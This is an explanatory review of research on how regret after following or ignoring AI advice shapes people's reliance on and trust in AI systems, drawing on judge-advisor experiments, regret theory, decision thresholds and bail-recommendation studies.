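# Regret after following AI advice and how it affects users' trust

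## What do regret, trust and reliance mean when someone takes advice?

Regret over AI advice is the bad feeling people have when they learn that a different response to the advice would have turned out better. They can regret following a recommendation from a chatbot, forecasting tool or other AI system, or regret ignoring one. Psychologists and economists have studied regret and advice taking for decades, mostly with human advisors or no advisor at all. AI researchers have adopted their methods to find out why people rely on AI systems too much or too little.

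Suppose a traveller finds a flight for $300 and is about to buy it. A chatbot advises her to wait a week because fares on that route usually fall. She waits, and the fare rises to $380. Now suppose she had planned to wait, the chatbot advised her to buy at once, and she waited anyway. Waiting leaves her $80 worse off in both cases, but in the first she followed bad advice and in the second she ignored good advice. The few experiments comparing these cases suggest that people regret the mistake more when they made it by following advice.

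The traveller's chatbot only gives advice. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) uses "advice" to mean input that leaves the decision to the human, and excludes systems that act by themselves. This distinction matters because regret requires a choice of one's own. If an AI agent had decided whether to buy the ticket without asking, the traveller could regret handing over the job, but not a decision about the fare.

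### How researchers measure advice taking

Most of the evidence on how people use advice comes from judge-advisor experiments. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, credit the design to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). The participant is the "judge", who makes the decision, and the "advisor" only gives an opinion. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

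*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018) reports a typical study. Fifty people estimated the number of coins in a glass from six photographs. They then saw the photographs again, along with their own first estimates and an advisor's, and estimated once more. The researchers had set the advisor's figures 20% above or below the true number. Participants received an extra notebook for an estimate within 10% of the true number.

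The usual measure of what the advice did is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses 100 coins, learns that the advisor guessed 140, and settles on 110, they have moved 10 of the 40 coins between the two guesses. The weight given to the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

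Wang and Du found an average weight of advice of 0.24. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, judge-advisor studies typically report a mean of about 0.3. The largest pooled figure is 0.39, which Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) found in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* by combining 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. They could not rule out that journals had favoured studies with larger effects, so the true average may be lower.

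Either way, people give their own first answer more than half the weight, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. This usually makes their final answers less accurate. If the glass held 120 coins, the average of 100 and 140 would have been right, while 110 is ten short. Averaging is sensible when the two guesses are independent and about equally good, so researchers often treat a weight of 0.5 on the advice as the benchmark. Participants came close to it (0.48) when the experimenters' description of the advisor suggested high quality. The weight was 0.37 with a neutral description and 0.32 with an unflattering one. In the analysis by Bailey and colleagues, the apparent quality of the advice had an independent effect but its actual accuracy did not, though they could code accuracy for only about a third of the results.

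A mean weight of 0.25 could come from a group in which everybody moved a quarter of the way to the advice, or from one in which a quarter of the people adopted it fully and the rest ignored it. Researchers commonly set the weight to zero when somebody moves away from the advice, so people who react against an advisor are counted the same as people who ignore one. The weight also doesn't show whether moving was wise. If the glass held 100 coins, the advice pulled the person away from a correct answer, but if it held 140, the person should have moved further than 110.

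### Four ways a disagreement can end

Mistakes are easier to sort when a choice has only two options. The traveller can buy or wait, and a participant in an experiment can call a hotel review genuine or fake. If the user and the AI disagree, one of them is right, and the user either follows the AI or does not. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) bases its definitions on these four outcomes.

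| | AI right, user's first answer wrong | AI wrong, user's first answer right |
|---|---|---|
| User follows the AI | Correct reliance on the AI | Over-reliance: the user may regret having followed |
| User ignores the AI | Under-reliance: the user may regret having ignored | Correct self-reliance |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. These are the two cases in which responding differently would have led to a better outcome, so they are where regret over advice can arise.

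Schemmer and colleagues calculated two rates from the table. Relative AI reliance is how often the user switched to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the user kept their right answer when the AI was wrong. A perfect user would score 1 on both. Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

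Cases in which the user and the AI agree from the start do not count towards either rate because, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or simply held the same view. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that ten used the two rates, while ten scored only whether the final answer matched right or wrong advice. The simpler scoring counts users as over-reliant if they were wrong before seeing any advice and a wrong AI then confirmed their answer, even though the advice did not change it.

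In the hotel review study, 200 people each judged 16 reviews before and after seeing an AI's verdict. The researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Participants who saw the verdict alone scored 29.59% on relative AI reliance and 71.87% on relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the high self-reliance score as a sign that people could tell when the AI was wrong. But it may instead reflect a tendency to keep the first answer whether the AI was right or wrong, since participants switched on about 30% of the occasions when it was right and about 28% of those when it was wrong.

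If the AI is right in half of all disagreements, people who behave like these participants will make about two and a half times as many mistakes by ignoring advice as by following it. They will therefore have more occasions to regret ignoring advice, whichever regret is stronger. But these participants had no occasion to regret anything, because the researchers gave no feedback on the 16 main reviews. An experiment on regret has to tell participants the outcome after their final answer, and preferably include another round to see what they do next.

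Judging whether someone over- or under-relied on advice also requires a right answer, and much of what people ask chatbots has none. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice. Regret does not require a right answer, so a person who left a job on a chatbot's advice can regret it even if nobody can prove that staying was correct. People may also rely more on advice in these cases. For advisors with neutral descriptions, Bailey and colleagues found an average weight on advice of 0.55 for subjective or uncertain estimates and 0.35 for objective ones.

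### Regret, disappointment and blame

People feel regret when they see that a different choice of their own would have turned out better, and disappointment when circumstances make an outcome worse than they expected. In *Once bitten, twice shy*, Marcatto, Cosulich and Ferrante (2015) distinguish the two by what a person compares the outcome with. Someone who feels regret compares it with what another choice would have brought, while someone who feels disappointment compares it with what the same choice could have brought with better luck. If the traveller learns that the airline added $80 to every ticket, including those already bought, she has reason to be disappointed but not to regret waiting.

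Blame is a judgement about who is responsible. The traveller can blame the chatbot, the company behind it or herself. Even if she blames the chatbot, she may still regret listening to it, because that was her choice. People seek advice partly to share responsibility, which Schultze and colleagues list among the functions of advice, along with saving effort and confirming what one already thinks.

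Marcatto and colleagues produced regret and disappointment separately in a blackjack game without an advisor. They had 105 students play against a computer for a five-euro prize, and rigged the cards so that every player reached 18, where stopping is the sensible choice. Those who stopped lost to a dealer with 19. Half of them then saw that the next card would have been a 2, which would have won them the round. The others saw an 8, so they would have lost anyway. The two groups felt about equally bad overall, but average regret on a seven-point scale was 3.21 among players who saw the 2 and 1.31 among those who saw the 8.

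All of them then reached 18 a second time. Of the 45 who had missed the 2, 20 took another card, compared with 11 of the 45 who had missed the 8. So regret put people off a choice that was still the best. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the stakes were small.

The same experiment shows that a good decision can end badly, since players who were right to stop at 18 still lost. Likewise, if fares on that route usually fall, the chatbot's advice to wait may have been the best available, even though the traveller will regret taking it. It is also unclear how the regret will affect her later choices, because waiting and following the chatbot's advice were the same decision. If she regrets waiting, she would buy early next time, even if the chatbot again advises against it. If she regrets following the chatbot, she may stop listening to advice about anything. The blackjack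 players had no advisor, so their behaviour does not show which is more likely.

Experienced regret is the regret a person feels once the outcome is known. Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects, before choosing, to feel if the choice goes wrong. According to the encyclopedia article *Anticipated regret* (2018), experienced regret helps people correct mistakes, and anticipated regret helps them avoid making them.

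In 1982, Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* and a paper by Loomes and Sugden each proposed a theory of choice based on anticipated regret. In regret theory, an option's value depends on its payoff and on how that compares with what the rejected option would have paid. People may therefore accept a lower average payoff to avoid a painful comparison. The traveller might buy at $300 even though she believes waiting is the better bet, because she can picture how she would feel if the fare went up.

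Marcatto and colleagues tested whether experiencing regret makes people more afraid of future regret. Another group of students played the blackjack round and then a game in which they could turn over as many of ten cards as they liked. Nine of the cards paid half a euro each and one wiped out the winnings, so players anxious to avoid regret should have stopped early. Players who had just regretted stopping in the blackjack round turned over more cards than the rest, and 14 of those 25 went on until they hit the losing card. The researchers concluded that regret had turned these players against stopping and had not made them more careful.

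### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a user's belief about how good an advisor is, together with the willingness to depend on it. Reliance is what the user does with the advice. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank advisor but follows the advisor's recommendation as the best option on offer. People also sometimes reject a particular piece of advice from an advisor they trust.

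Trust and reliance did not change together in the hotel-review experiment. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict switched to the right answer more often than the others (38.87% against 29.59%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance). Yet they rated their trust in the AI almost the same, at 4.40 on a seven-point scale against 4.45. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

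Trust is one of several influences on reliance. Wang and Du told some participants that the advisor was trained in the coin task and others that it was not. Average trust on a scale from 0 to 6 was 3.88 for the trained advisor and 1.75 for the untrained one, and the weight of advice was 0.51 and 0.20. The trained advisor's figures were also more accurate, so the description may not explain the whole difference. In another of their studies, half of the participants saw blurred versions of the photographs. They trusted the advisor no more than the others did, but they were less sure of their own estimates and gave the advice more weight (0.45 against 0.36). A user who relies less on an AI after a bad outcome may therefore think less of the AI, or may have become more confident in their own judgement.

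Calibrated trust matches how often the advisor is right. If the chatbot's advice on fares is right eight times in ten, a traveller with calibrated trust expects it to fail twice in ten, and one expensive ticket should not change her opinion much. People do not seem to judge mistakes so evenly. Baines and colleagues report that past mistakes tend to count more heavily against AI advisors than against human ones. This is part of what researchers call algorithm aversion, which means choosing a worse human judge over an algorithm.

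Trust can also rise for no good reason, before anything has gone wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. They followed its overall advice more often when the two conclusions matched, although the AI was, by design, right 75% of the time whether they matched or not.

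## Is a mistake regretted more after following advice or after ignoring it?

People seem to regret a loss more when it results from following someone's suggestion than when it results from ignoring one. Before choosing, though, people in some experiments expected to regret following the suggestion more than ignoring it, while in others they expected the opposite.

The main experiments all used human advisors, so applying their results to chatbots is an inference. There is less research on AI advice. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked people to imagine following or rejecting advice from an AI or an expert. In *Following wrong suggestions*, Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019) found no difference in regret between a shop clerk's bad suggestion and an algorithm's.

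### What people expect to regret

Tzini and Jain (2017), in *The Role of Anticipated Regret in Advice Taking*, studied people who already had an answer and could change it after seeing advice. They compared how much regret people expected from following advice that made their answer worse with how much they expected from ignoring advice that would have improved it. Participants expected more regret from following bad advice, both in an imagined scenario and in a judgement task.

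The regret asymmetry is the gap between the regret a user expects from wrongly following advice and from wrongly ignoring it. Suppose the traveller is about to buy her $300 ticket and the chatbot advises her to wait. She expects regret of 6 out of 10 if she waits and the fare rises, and 4 out of 10 if she buys anyway and the fare falls, so her regret asymmetry is 2. Another traveller might expect 9 out of 10 in both cases. He dreads a mistake more than she does, but his asymmetry is zero, so fear of regret gives him no reason to prefer his own plan to the chatbot's.

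Tzini and Jain found that the larger this gap was, the less advice people took. That link doesn't prove that regret was the cause, because a low opinion of the advisor would probably make people both expect to regret following the advice and take less of it.

Sherman, Crawford and McConnell (2004), in *Looking Ahead as a Technique to Reduce Resistance*, also expected people to fear the regret of following advice more than the regret of ignoring it, but they found the reverse. They wanted to explain reactance, the tendency to do the opposite of what somebody pushes us to do. The usual explanation is that people want to restore a freedom the other person has threatened. Sherman and colleagues suspected that regret also played a part. If people think they would regret a loss more after obeying than after defying, then defying seems safer.

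Participants read about two investors, Mr Paul and Mr George, who were each deciding between two stocks. Both men received advice from a stockbroker, a friend or a stranger. Mr Paul followed the advice and Mr George went against it, and both then learned that the other stock would have left them $1,200 better off. Participants rated how much regret each man would feel and picked the one who would feel more.

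| Who gave the advice | Regret of the man who followed it | Regret of the man who went against it | Participants who thought the man who went against it felt more regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockbroker | 5.16 | 7.19 | 86% |
| Friend | 5.85 | 7.04 | 74% |
| Stranger | 6.04 | 6.65 | 58% |

Participants thought a mistake would feel worse after ignoring advice than after following it, whoever had given the advice, although the gap shrank from about two points with a stockbroker to 0.6 with a stranger. The researchers got the same overall result with stories about gambles and lotteries, and when participants imagined themselves in the story.

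These participants were only guessing how a story would feel. In a 2002 experiment described in the same chapter of Knowles and Linn's *Resistance and Persuasion* (2004), Crawford, McConnell, Lewis and Sherman had people make a choice themselves by betting on one of two equally attractive football teams. Another student, secretly working with the researchers, told some participants, "You definitely have to pick Team X," and pushed others to pick Team Y.

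Half of the participants then rated how much regret they would feel if they bet on each team and lost. When the student had pushed Team X, they expected regret of 4.10 if they lost after obeying the student, and 5.20 if they lost after defying the student. When the student had pushed Team Y, the figures were 4.31 and 4.81. Like the readers of the investor story, they expected to feel worse if they had gone against the other person.

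Answering these questions about regret made people much more likely to bet as the student urged. Among those who answered them first, 73% bet on Team X when the student pushed it, and 74% bet on Team Y when the student pushed that. Among those who went straight to the bet, the figures were 32% and 15%.

Sherman and colleagues concluded that people don't think about future regret on their own when somebody is pressing them to choose. They described defiance as a quick, nearly automatic reaction and said that obedience in this setting came from more deliberate thought. But the people who rated their regret had longer to think before betting, so some of them may have obeyed because their irritation with the student had faded. A comparison group that answered unrelated questions would have helped rule this out.

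### What people feel after losing

The football bettors who had predicted their regret were wrong about it. After learning that their chosen team had lost, all participants rated their regret. Those who had obeyed the student regretted their bet more than those who had defied the student, whether or not they had thought about regret in advance.

People chose whether to obey or defy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Perhaps people who give in to pressure are also more prone to regret. But a large majority of the people who had thought about regret obeyed, compared with a small minority of those who had not, so the people who obeyed were probably rather different in the two conditions. Obedience still went with more regret in both, which makes the objection less persuasive.

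The student's remark was also closer to an order than to advice, because the student gave no reasons and had no better information about football. People may resent losing because of an order more than losing because of a considered opinion, so the experiment may overstate how much they regret following ordinary advice.

Woolley and Sah (2025) found a similar mismatch in self-blame in *Kicking Yourself*, across five studies with 3,200 participants. One study was in person, with 200 people and physical prizes, and the other four were online. Participants chose between two lotteries, one with clearly better prizes. Some first received a suggestion to take the worse lottery from an adviser who knew no more about it than they did. In four of the five studies, participants ended up with the smallest possible prize, 10 cents (Neuroscience News, *Ignoring Your Better Judgment Increases Regret and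 Self-Blame*).

Participants who had received the suggestion felt more to blame for the result than people who had chosen alone, and felt they had had more control over it. According to Woolley and Sah, someone who gave up the better lottery can easily picture having kept it after the loss. This makes the result seem more avoidable, so the person feels more to blame. It made no difference whether participants had asked for the suggestion.

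Woolley and Sah compared following an adviser with choosing alone, so their studies don't test following advice against ignoring it. Because the adviser recommended the worse lottery, the studies cover over-reliance but not under-reliance, where someone ignores good advice and does worse as a result. The comparison also doesn't separate regret over taking advice from regret over the choice itself. People choosing alone had little reason to take the worse lottery, so those who followed the advice may have blamed themselves for holding a poor ticket as much as for listening to somebody.

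Woolley and Sah also measured culpability, which is not the same as regret, although people who feel responsible for a bad choice usually regret it more. Their results support the football experiment in one respect, because having another person's suggestion to point to did not make a loss easier to bear. People felt more culpable when they followed a poor suggestion against their own judgement, but not when they rejected a poor suggestion or followed one that agreed with their judgement.

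### Whether the choice was easy to justify

In Tzini and Jain's second study, participants thought their own first decision was easier to justify than the advice. This difference affected how much regret they expected, which in turn affected how much advice they took. People may find their own decision easier to justify because they know how they reached it, but often see only the advisor's conclusion. The traveller can list her reasons for buying now, such as a fixed holiday date. If she waits and the fare rises, she can only say that the chatbot told her to wait.

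This fits decision justification theory, in which Connolly and Zeelenberg proposed that people regret a choice more when they cannot justify it and blame themselves for it. In *The impact of doubt on the experience of regret*, van de Calseyde, Zeelenberg and Evers (2018) tested this against a rival theory that attributes regret mainly to surprise. They studied people who began to doubt a decision before they knew the result. If surprise makes regret worse, these people should feel less regret, because they half expected a bad result. If self-blame makes it worse, they should feel more, because they had a warning that they might be wrong.

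Across six sets of studies and two pilots, with 2,268 people in total, those who had doubted their decision felt more regret and blamed themselves more. In one of the pilots, 101 people described a time when they had picked one option and later realised that another was better. The more they had doubted their choice between making it and realising this, the more they regretted it. Doubt before the decision had no such effect.

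Advice often causes this kind of doubt, because an advisor who disagrees gives the person an argument against what they had in mind. The traveller may keep thinking about her reasons for buying if she waits, or about the chatbot's warning if she buys. Doubt will make following the advice more painful than ignoring it only if she finds her own reasons more convincing than the chatbot's, as Tzini and Jain's participants tended to.

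*What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, a study of adults' life regrets, also found that people who thought a decision was better justified regretted it less intensely. The study relied on memories, however, and people may come to see a decision as unjustified because they regret it.

In their fourth study, Tzini and Jain changed how justifiable the advice seemed, instead of just measuring it, by asking some participants to come up with their own reasons in favour of it. These participants took more of the advice, and a mediation analysis suggested that the reasons worked by making the advice seem more justifiable and lowering the regret people expected from following it.

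This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers caused the change. It is still hard to be sure that regret was responsible. Someone who writes down three reasons to wait for a cheaper fare may become convinced that the fare will fall, and so expect less regret only because they think they are less likely to be wrong. Finding reasons could also make people more receptive to bad advice, since people can think of a reason for almost anything.

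An advisor's expertise should work in much the same way, because "the expert said so" is itself a justification. In their third study, Tzini and Jain examined how expertise affects justifiability, expected regret and receptiveness. The results from the investor story also fit this expectation. Participants attributed the least regret to the man who had followed a stockbroker (5.16), more to the man who had followed a stranger (6.04), and the most to the man who had gone against the stockbroker.

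A simpler explanation, which does not depend on justification, is that people might regret following advice more because it is more often an action. According to *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023), most people recognise that mistaken actions generally hurt more than failures to act that turn out equally badly. Following advice often means doing something, while ignoring it often means carrying on as before.

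The traveller's two cases help to separate these explanations, because she waited and lost $80 both when she followed the chatbot and when she ignored it. If regret depended only on whether she acted, she should regret both equally. If she regrets following more, it must be because she changed her plan or listened to the chatbot. An experiment like this would test the effect of advice more fairly than one in which following always means acting.

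### Why people expect different things

The experiments on felt regret and self-blame consistently found that following a poor suggestion is painful. Findings differ on what people expect. Tzini and Jain's participants expected a mistake to hurt more after following advice, while the football bettors and the readers of the investor story expected it to hurt more after ignoring advice.

The football researchers prompted people to think about regret. This explains why the bettors' choices changed, since people who went straight to the bet behaved quite differently. It doesn't explain why the bettors expected to regret ignoring the advice, because Tzini and Jain also asked their participants how much regret they expected and got the opposite answer.

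However, the regret people are asked to imagine can affect their choice. Sherman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Boninger, Gleicher and Strathman, in which some people imagined paying for insurance in a game and not needing it, while others imagined going without and needing it. Each group then tended to make the choice that would spare them the regret they had imagined. Life insurance sellers use the same method when they ask customers to imagine dying and leaving their families without money. An adviser who mentions only the regret of ignoring the advice could therefore make people more likely to follow it, whether or not it is good.

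Tzini and Jain might also have found the opposite pattern because their participants had less faith in the adviser. People expected to regret ignoring a stranger's advice less than ignoring a stockbroker's, and to regret following the stranger's advice more. But even with a stranger, 58% of readers thought that ignoring the advice would hurt more than following it. The bettors in the football experiment also expected to regret defying a student who had no special knowledge. Less expertise seems to narrow the gap between the two kinds of regret, but it did not reverse the gap in these experiments.

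A third difference is whether people compare their options side by side. Woolley and Sah found that people who do this expect to feel less culpable if they follow a suggestion and it goes wrong, while people who actually experience one of the options feel more culpable. In the football experiment, the half of the bettors who were asked about regret also rated both possible losses beforehand but experienced only one. When people consider both options, going against somebody may look like taking a risk on purpose. After a loss, they have only one choice to think about, and they can easily think "if only I hadn't listened".

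This explains well why people misjudge their feelings, but it explains the conflict between the two sets of expectations less well. Tzini and Jain calculated the difference between the regret expected from following advice and the regret expected from ignoring it, which suggests that their participants, too, had considered both mistakes.

The most promising explanation is that the result depends on whether people had their own answer before the advice arrived. Tzini and Jain's participants did, and were deciding whether to revise it, while the football bettors were choosing between two equally attractive teams and the investors in the story were still undecided. People who already have an answer must abandon it to follow the advice. For people who don't, the other person's opinion may be the best reason available, so going against it looks like the choice that needs an excuse. Sherman and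 colleagues similarly argue that people see rejecting a request as a deliberate act, for which they would expect to blame themselves.

Kirkebøen, Vasaasen and Teigen, whose work van de Calseyde and colleagues cite, found that even without an advisor, people who switched from a correct option to a wrong one regretted it more than people who had chosen the wrong one directly. But none of the three sets of experiments on advice was designed to compare people who had a first answer with people who did not. Abandoning an answer also doesn't explain why the football bettors who obeyed felt more regret after losing, since they had no first answer to abandon. Perhaps the student's order seemed like a reason for their bet before the game but not afterwards.

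If the explanation is right, the way people use an AI will affect which mistake they fear. A doctor who reads a scan before seeing the AI's diagnosis is like Tzini and Jain's participants, and will tend to fear giving up a correct diagnosis to follow the AI. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two unfamiliar laptops to buy is more like the undecided investors, and will tend to fear ignoring good advice. Whether that fear changes the decision depends on how likely the AI is to be right and how much is at stake.

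## How much regret does it take to change whether people follow advice?

A little extra regret can change whether the user follows the advice when the user and the AI are about equally likely to be right, but it takes a lot when the AI is much more likely to be right. A calculation shows how much regret is needed when they disagree over two options, such as buying a ticket now or waiting.

### A rule for two options

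Suppose the traveller wants to buy, the chatbot advises her to wait, and one of them is right. Let q be the chance that the chatbot is right. A mistake costs her 1 in lost money. She also expects regret worth F if she makes the mistake by following the chatbot, or G if she makes it by ignoring the chatbot.

Following is a mistake with a chance of 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q)(1 + F). Ignoring is a mistake with a chance of q, so its expected cost is q(1 + G). She prefers to follow when the first cost is lower than the second, which works out as:

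q > (1 + F) / (2 + F + G)

The right-hand side is her threshold, the chance of being right that the advice has to exceed before she will take it.

If F and G are equal, the threshold is 0.5 regardless of their size, so she follows the chatbot whenever it is more likely to be right than she is, just as she would if she felt no regret.

Now let F be 0.5 and G be 0, so that a mistake hurts 50% more when she made it by following the chatbot. Her threshold rises to 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. If the chatbot has a 55% chance of being right, she expects a loss of 0.55 from ignoring it and 0.675 from following it, so she ignores it. She is then right 45% of the time instead of 55%. Over 100 such disagreements, this under-reliance leads to ten more mistakes, which cost her $800 at $80 each.

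With F at 0 and G at 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.4. She follows the chatbot even when it has a 45% chance of being right, and again makes ten extra mistakes, this time through over-reliance.

Regret changes her decision only when q is between 0.5 and her threshold. If G is 0, she ignores advice that is probably right only when F is greater than (2q − 1)/(1 − q).

| Chance that the AI is right | Extra regret needed before the user ignores it (cost of the mistake = 1) |
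|---|---|
| 55% | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.5 |
| 70% | 1.33 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 8 |

The regret would have to be eight times as bad as losing the money to make her reject advice that is right nine times in ten. F is relative to the cost of the mistake, so it can be large when the stakes are small. When only 50 cents is at stake, feeling foolish could easily be worse than the loss.

The threshold depends on the ratio of 1 + F to 1 + G, not just on the gap between F and G. With F at 2.5 and G at 2, the gap is still 0.5 but the threshold is only 0.54. The regret asymmetry that Tzini and Jain measured is therefore only a rough guide to how much regret distorts a decision.

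Medical researchers use a similar rule to decide when to treat a patient who may not be ill. In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010) propose asking a physician to rate two regrets from 0 to 100, one for withholding a needed treatment and one for giving an unneeded one. If the ratings are 60 and 30, the physician should treat when the chance of disease is above 30/(60 + 30), or 33%. Each rating stands for the total harm of that mistake. If the traveller's ratings of 6 for following and 4 for ignoring mean the same thing, her threshold is 6/(6 + 4), which is again 0.6.

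Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tested the medical rule in *How do physicians decide to treat*. They asked 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, to decide without AI advice whether to treat imaginary patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia. Thresholds based on the participants' own regret ratings matched their decisions slightly better than thresholds based on published benefits and harms (odds ratio 1.49, p = 0.056). A model that combined the two did better than either. But a physician who doubted the published figures would also have given different ratings, so the small advantage may not come from emotion.

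### Accurate trust and wrong choices

A user whose trust is perfectly calibrated can still rely on an AI too much or too little. The traveller with a threshold of 0.6 correctly believes that the chatbot has a 55% chance of being right, but she ignores its advice. Regret has made following bad advice seem worse to her without changing how likely she thinks the advice is to be wrong. Showing her the chatbot's record would not help, since she already knows how accurate it is.

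Whether she is making an error depends on whether regret counts as a loss. She gives up an average of $8 per disagreement to avoid the worse regret, which could be reasonable because she is the one who would feel it. The argument is weaker if she is wrong about how she will feel, as the football bettors were.

Other people misjudge advice because their beliefs are wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and overlooked the overlap between the AI's information and their own. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is not two separate pieces of evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that people who treat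 overlapping information as independent can make worse decisions with an AI than without one.

Researchers can distinguish distorted preferences from distorted beliefs by asking users, before they decide, how likely the AI is to be right. Suppose the true probability is 55%. A user who answers 55% and then ignores the advice has distorted preferences, meaning that she weighs following wrong advice differently from ignoring right advice. A user who answers 40% has distorted beliefs. The low average weight of advice in judge-advisor experiments could come from either.

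The two distortions can also cancel out. Suppose a user thinks the AI has a 45% chance of being right when the true figure is 55%, but also dreads ignoring it, which lowers her threshold for following it to 40%. She follows the AI, which is the better choice. If a designer removed her fear without correcting her belief, she would start rejecting good advice.

### When only overruling the AI costs extra

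*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents the best-developed model of how a recommendation can distort preferences. Its main example is a judge who must jail or release a defendant before trial, with an algorithm recommending one or the other. The judge may have information that the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court.

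The judge can make two kinds of mistake. Releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses the court date carries a loss of R, and jailing someone who would have done neither carries a loss of J. Correct decisions carry no loss. McLaughlin and Spiess add an extra loss that the judge feels only if the mistake went against the algorithm's recommendation.

| Mistake | Cost if the algorithm recommended it | Cost if the algorithm recommended the opposite |
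|---|---|---|
| Jailing wrongly | J | J + extra cost of jailing against advice |
| Releasing wrongly | R | R + extra cost of releasing against advice |

With no recommendation, the judge should release a defendant whose risk of causing trouble is at most J/(J + R), where J is the loss from wrongful jailing and R is the loss from wrongful release. A recommendation to release increases J, which raises the cut-off. A recommendation to jail increases R, which lowers it.

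If J and R are both 1 and both extra costs are 0.5, the cut-off is 50% with no recommendation, 60% after a recommendation to release and 40% after a recommendation to jail. Suppose the algorithm recommends jail and the judge puts the risk at 45% after considering everything, including what the recommendation implies about the defendant. Releasing the defendant is the better decision, but she chooses jail because the algorithm recommended it.

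In terms of the traveller's rule, this judge has a G of 0.5 and an F of 0. Because mistakes made by following carry no extra penalty, the model can only predict too much adherence. The larger the extra penalty for mistakes made by overruling, the more often the judge follows, until she overrules the algorithm only when she is certain. This wastes what she knows about the defendant and raises the public's expected losses. The effect is largest in hard cases, where she is likely to be wrong whatever she does. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. Without the extra penalty, a recommendation that the judge understands correctly never makes decisions worse on average.

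Adding a penalty for mistakes made by following advice could reverse the model's prediction, and people in the experiments on felt regret did feel worse after following it. So the model fits courts and hospitals, where people can be blamed for overruling an algorithm, better than it fits someone asking a chatbot about flights.

McLaughlin and Spiess give institutional reasons for the extra penalty. A doctor who harms a patient may have to show that the treatment followed accepted practice. A manager can explain a bad hire more easily if the pre-employment test recommended the candidate. The penalties are also uneven, because nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved or how well a rejected applicant would have worked. So judges probably have more to fear from overruling a recommendation to jail than a recommendation to release.

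McLaughlin and Spiess draw their psychological reason from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. They take the recommended action as the reference point, so a judge who follows the algorithm neither gains nor loses, while one who overrules it gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong. If J and R are equal and losses weigh one and a half times as much as gains, she needs to be more than 60% sure that the algorithm is wrong before overruling it, which is the same as an extra cost of 0.5.

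This is close to regret, but in regret theory a judge who followed the algorithm and was wrong would also compare her result with the one she would have got by overruling it. The model leaves out that comparison, which makes its prediction one-sided.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky's bail rules to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. Judges there already had algorithmic predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested or miss their court dates. In June 2011 the state began recommending against money bail, which defendants must pay before they can leave jail, when the predicted risk was low or moderate. The method of calculating the risk did not change.

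Lenient decisions rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who received the recommendation, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants, who did not. If recommendations matter only because they inform judges, this one should have had no effect.

The new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which Albright estimated they had used in about 80% of cases before the change. After allowing for this, she found that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, though judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the prediction.

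Albright's explanation is that judges lose less from a mistake when they follow a recommendation, because some of the blame moves to whoever designed it. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that judges lose more from a mistake when they overrule it. We can't tell from decisions alone which is right. A judge whose loss from a mistake is a third smaller when she follows (F = −1/3, G = 0) has a threshold of 0.4, and so does a judge whose loss is 50% larger when she overrules. Albright did not measure regret, and judges may have been responding to policy more than to fear of blame, since the recommendation may also have indicated how much risk the state was willing to accept.

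### Withholding some recommendations

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers can reduce over-adherence by programming an algorithm to give no recommendation when it is unsure. In borderline cases the algorithm has little to add, but any recommendation would still shift the judge's cut-off. With no recommendation, the judge who put the risk at 45% would go back to a cut-off of 0.5 and release the defendant. She could also infer that the algorithm's estimate was middling. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a well-designed system that can withhold recommendations does at least as well as either the judge or the algorithm alone.

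Some systems show a risk score and leave the user to infer the recommendation. Hiding the middling scores in these systems gives users less information, but it can still improve their decisions if the inferred recommendation would distort them enough. This works only if users do not take a hidden score as a hint that the risk is very high or very low. Another option is to give the distorting recommendation less often. If judges are afraid to overrule a recommendation to jail, the algorithm should recommend jail only at higher levels of risk.

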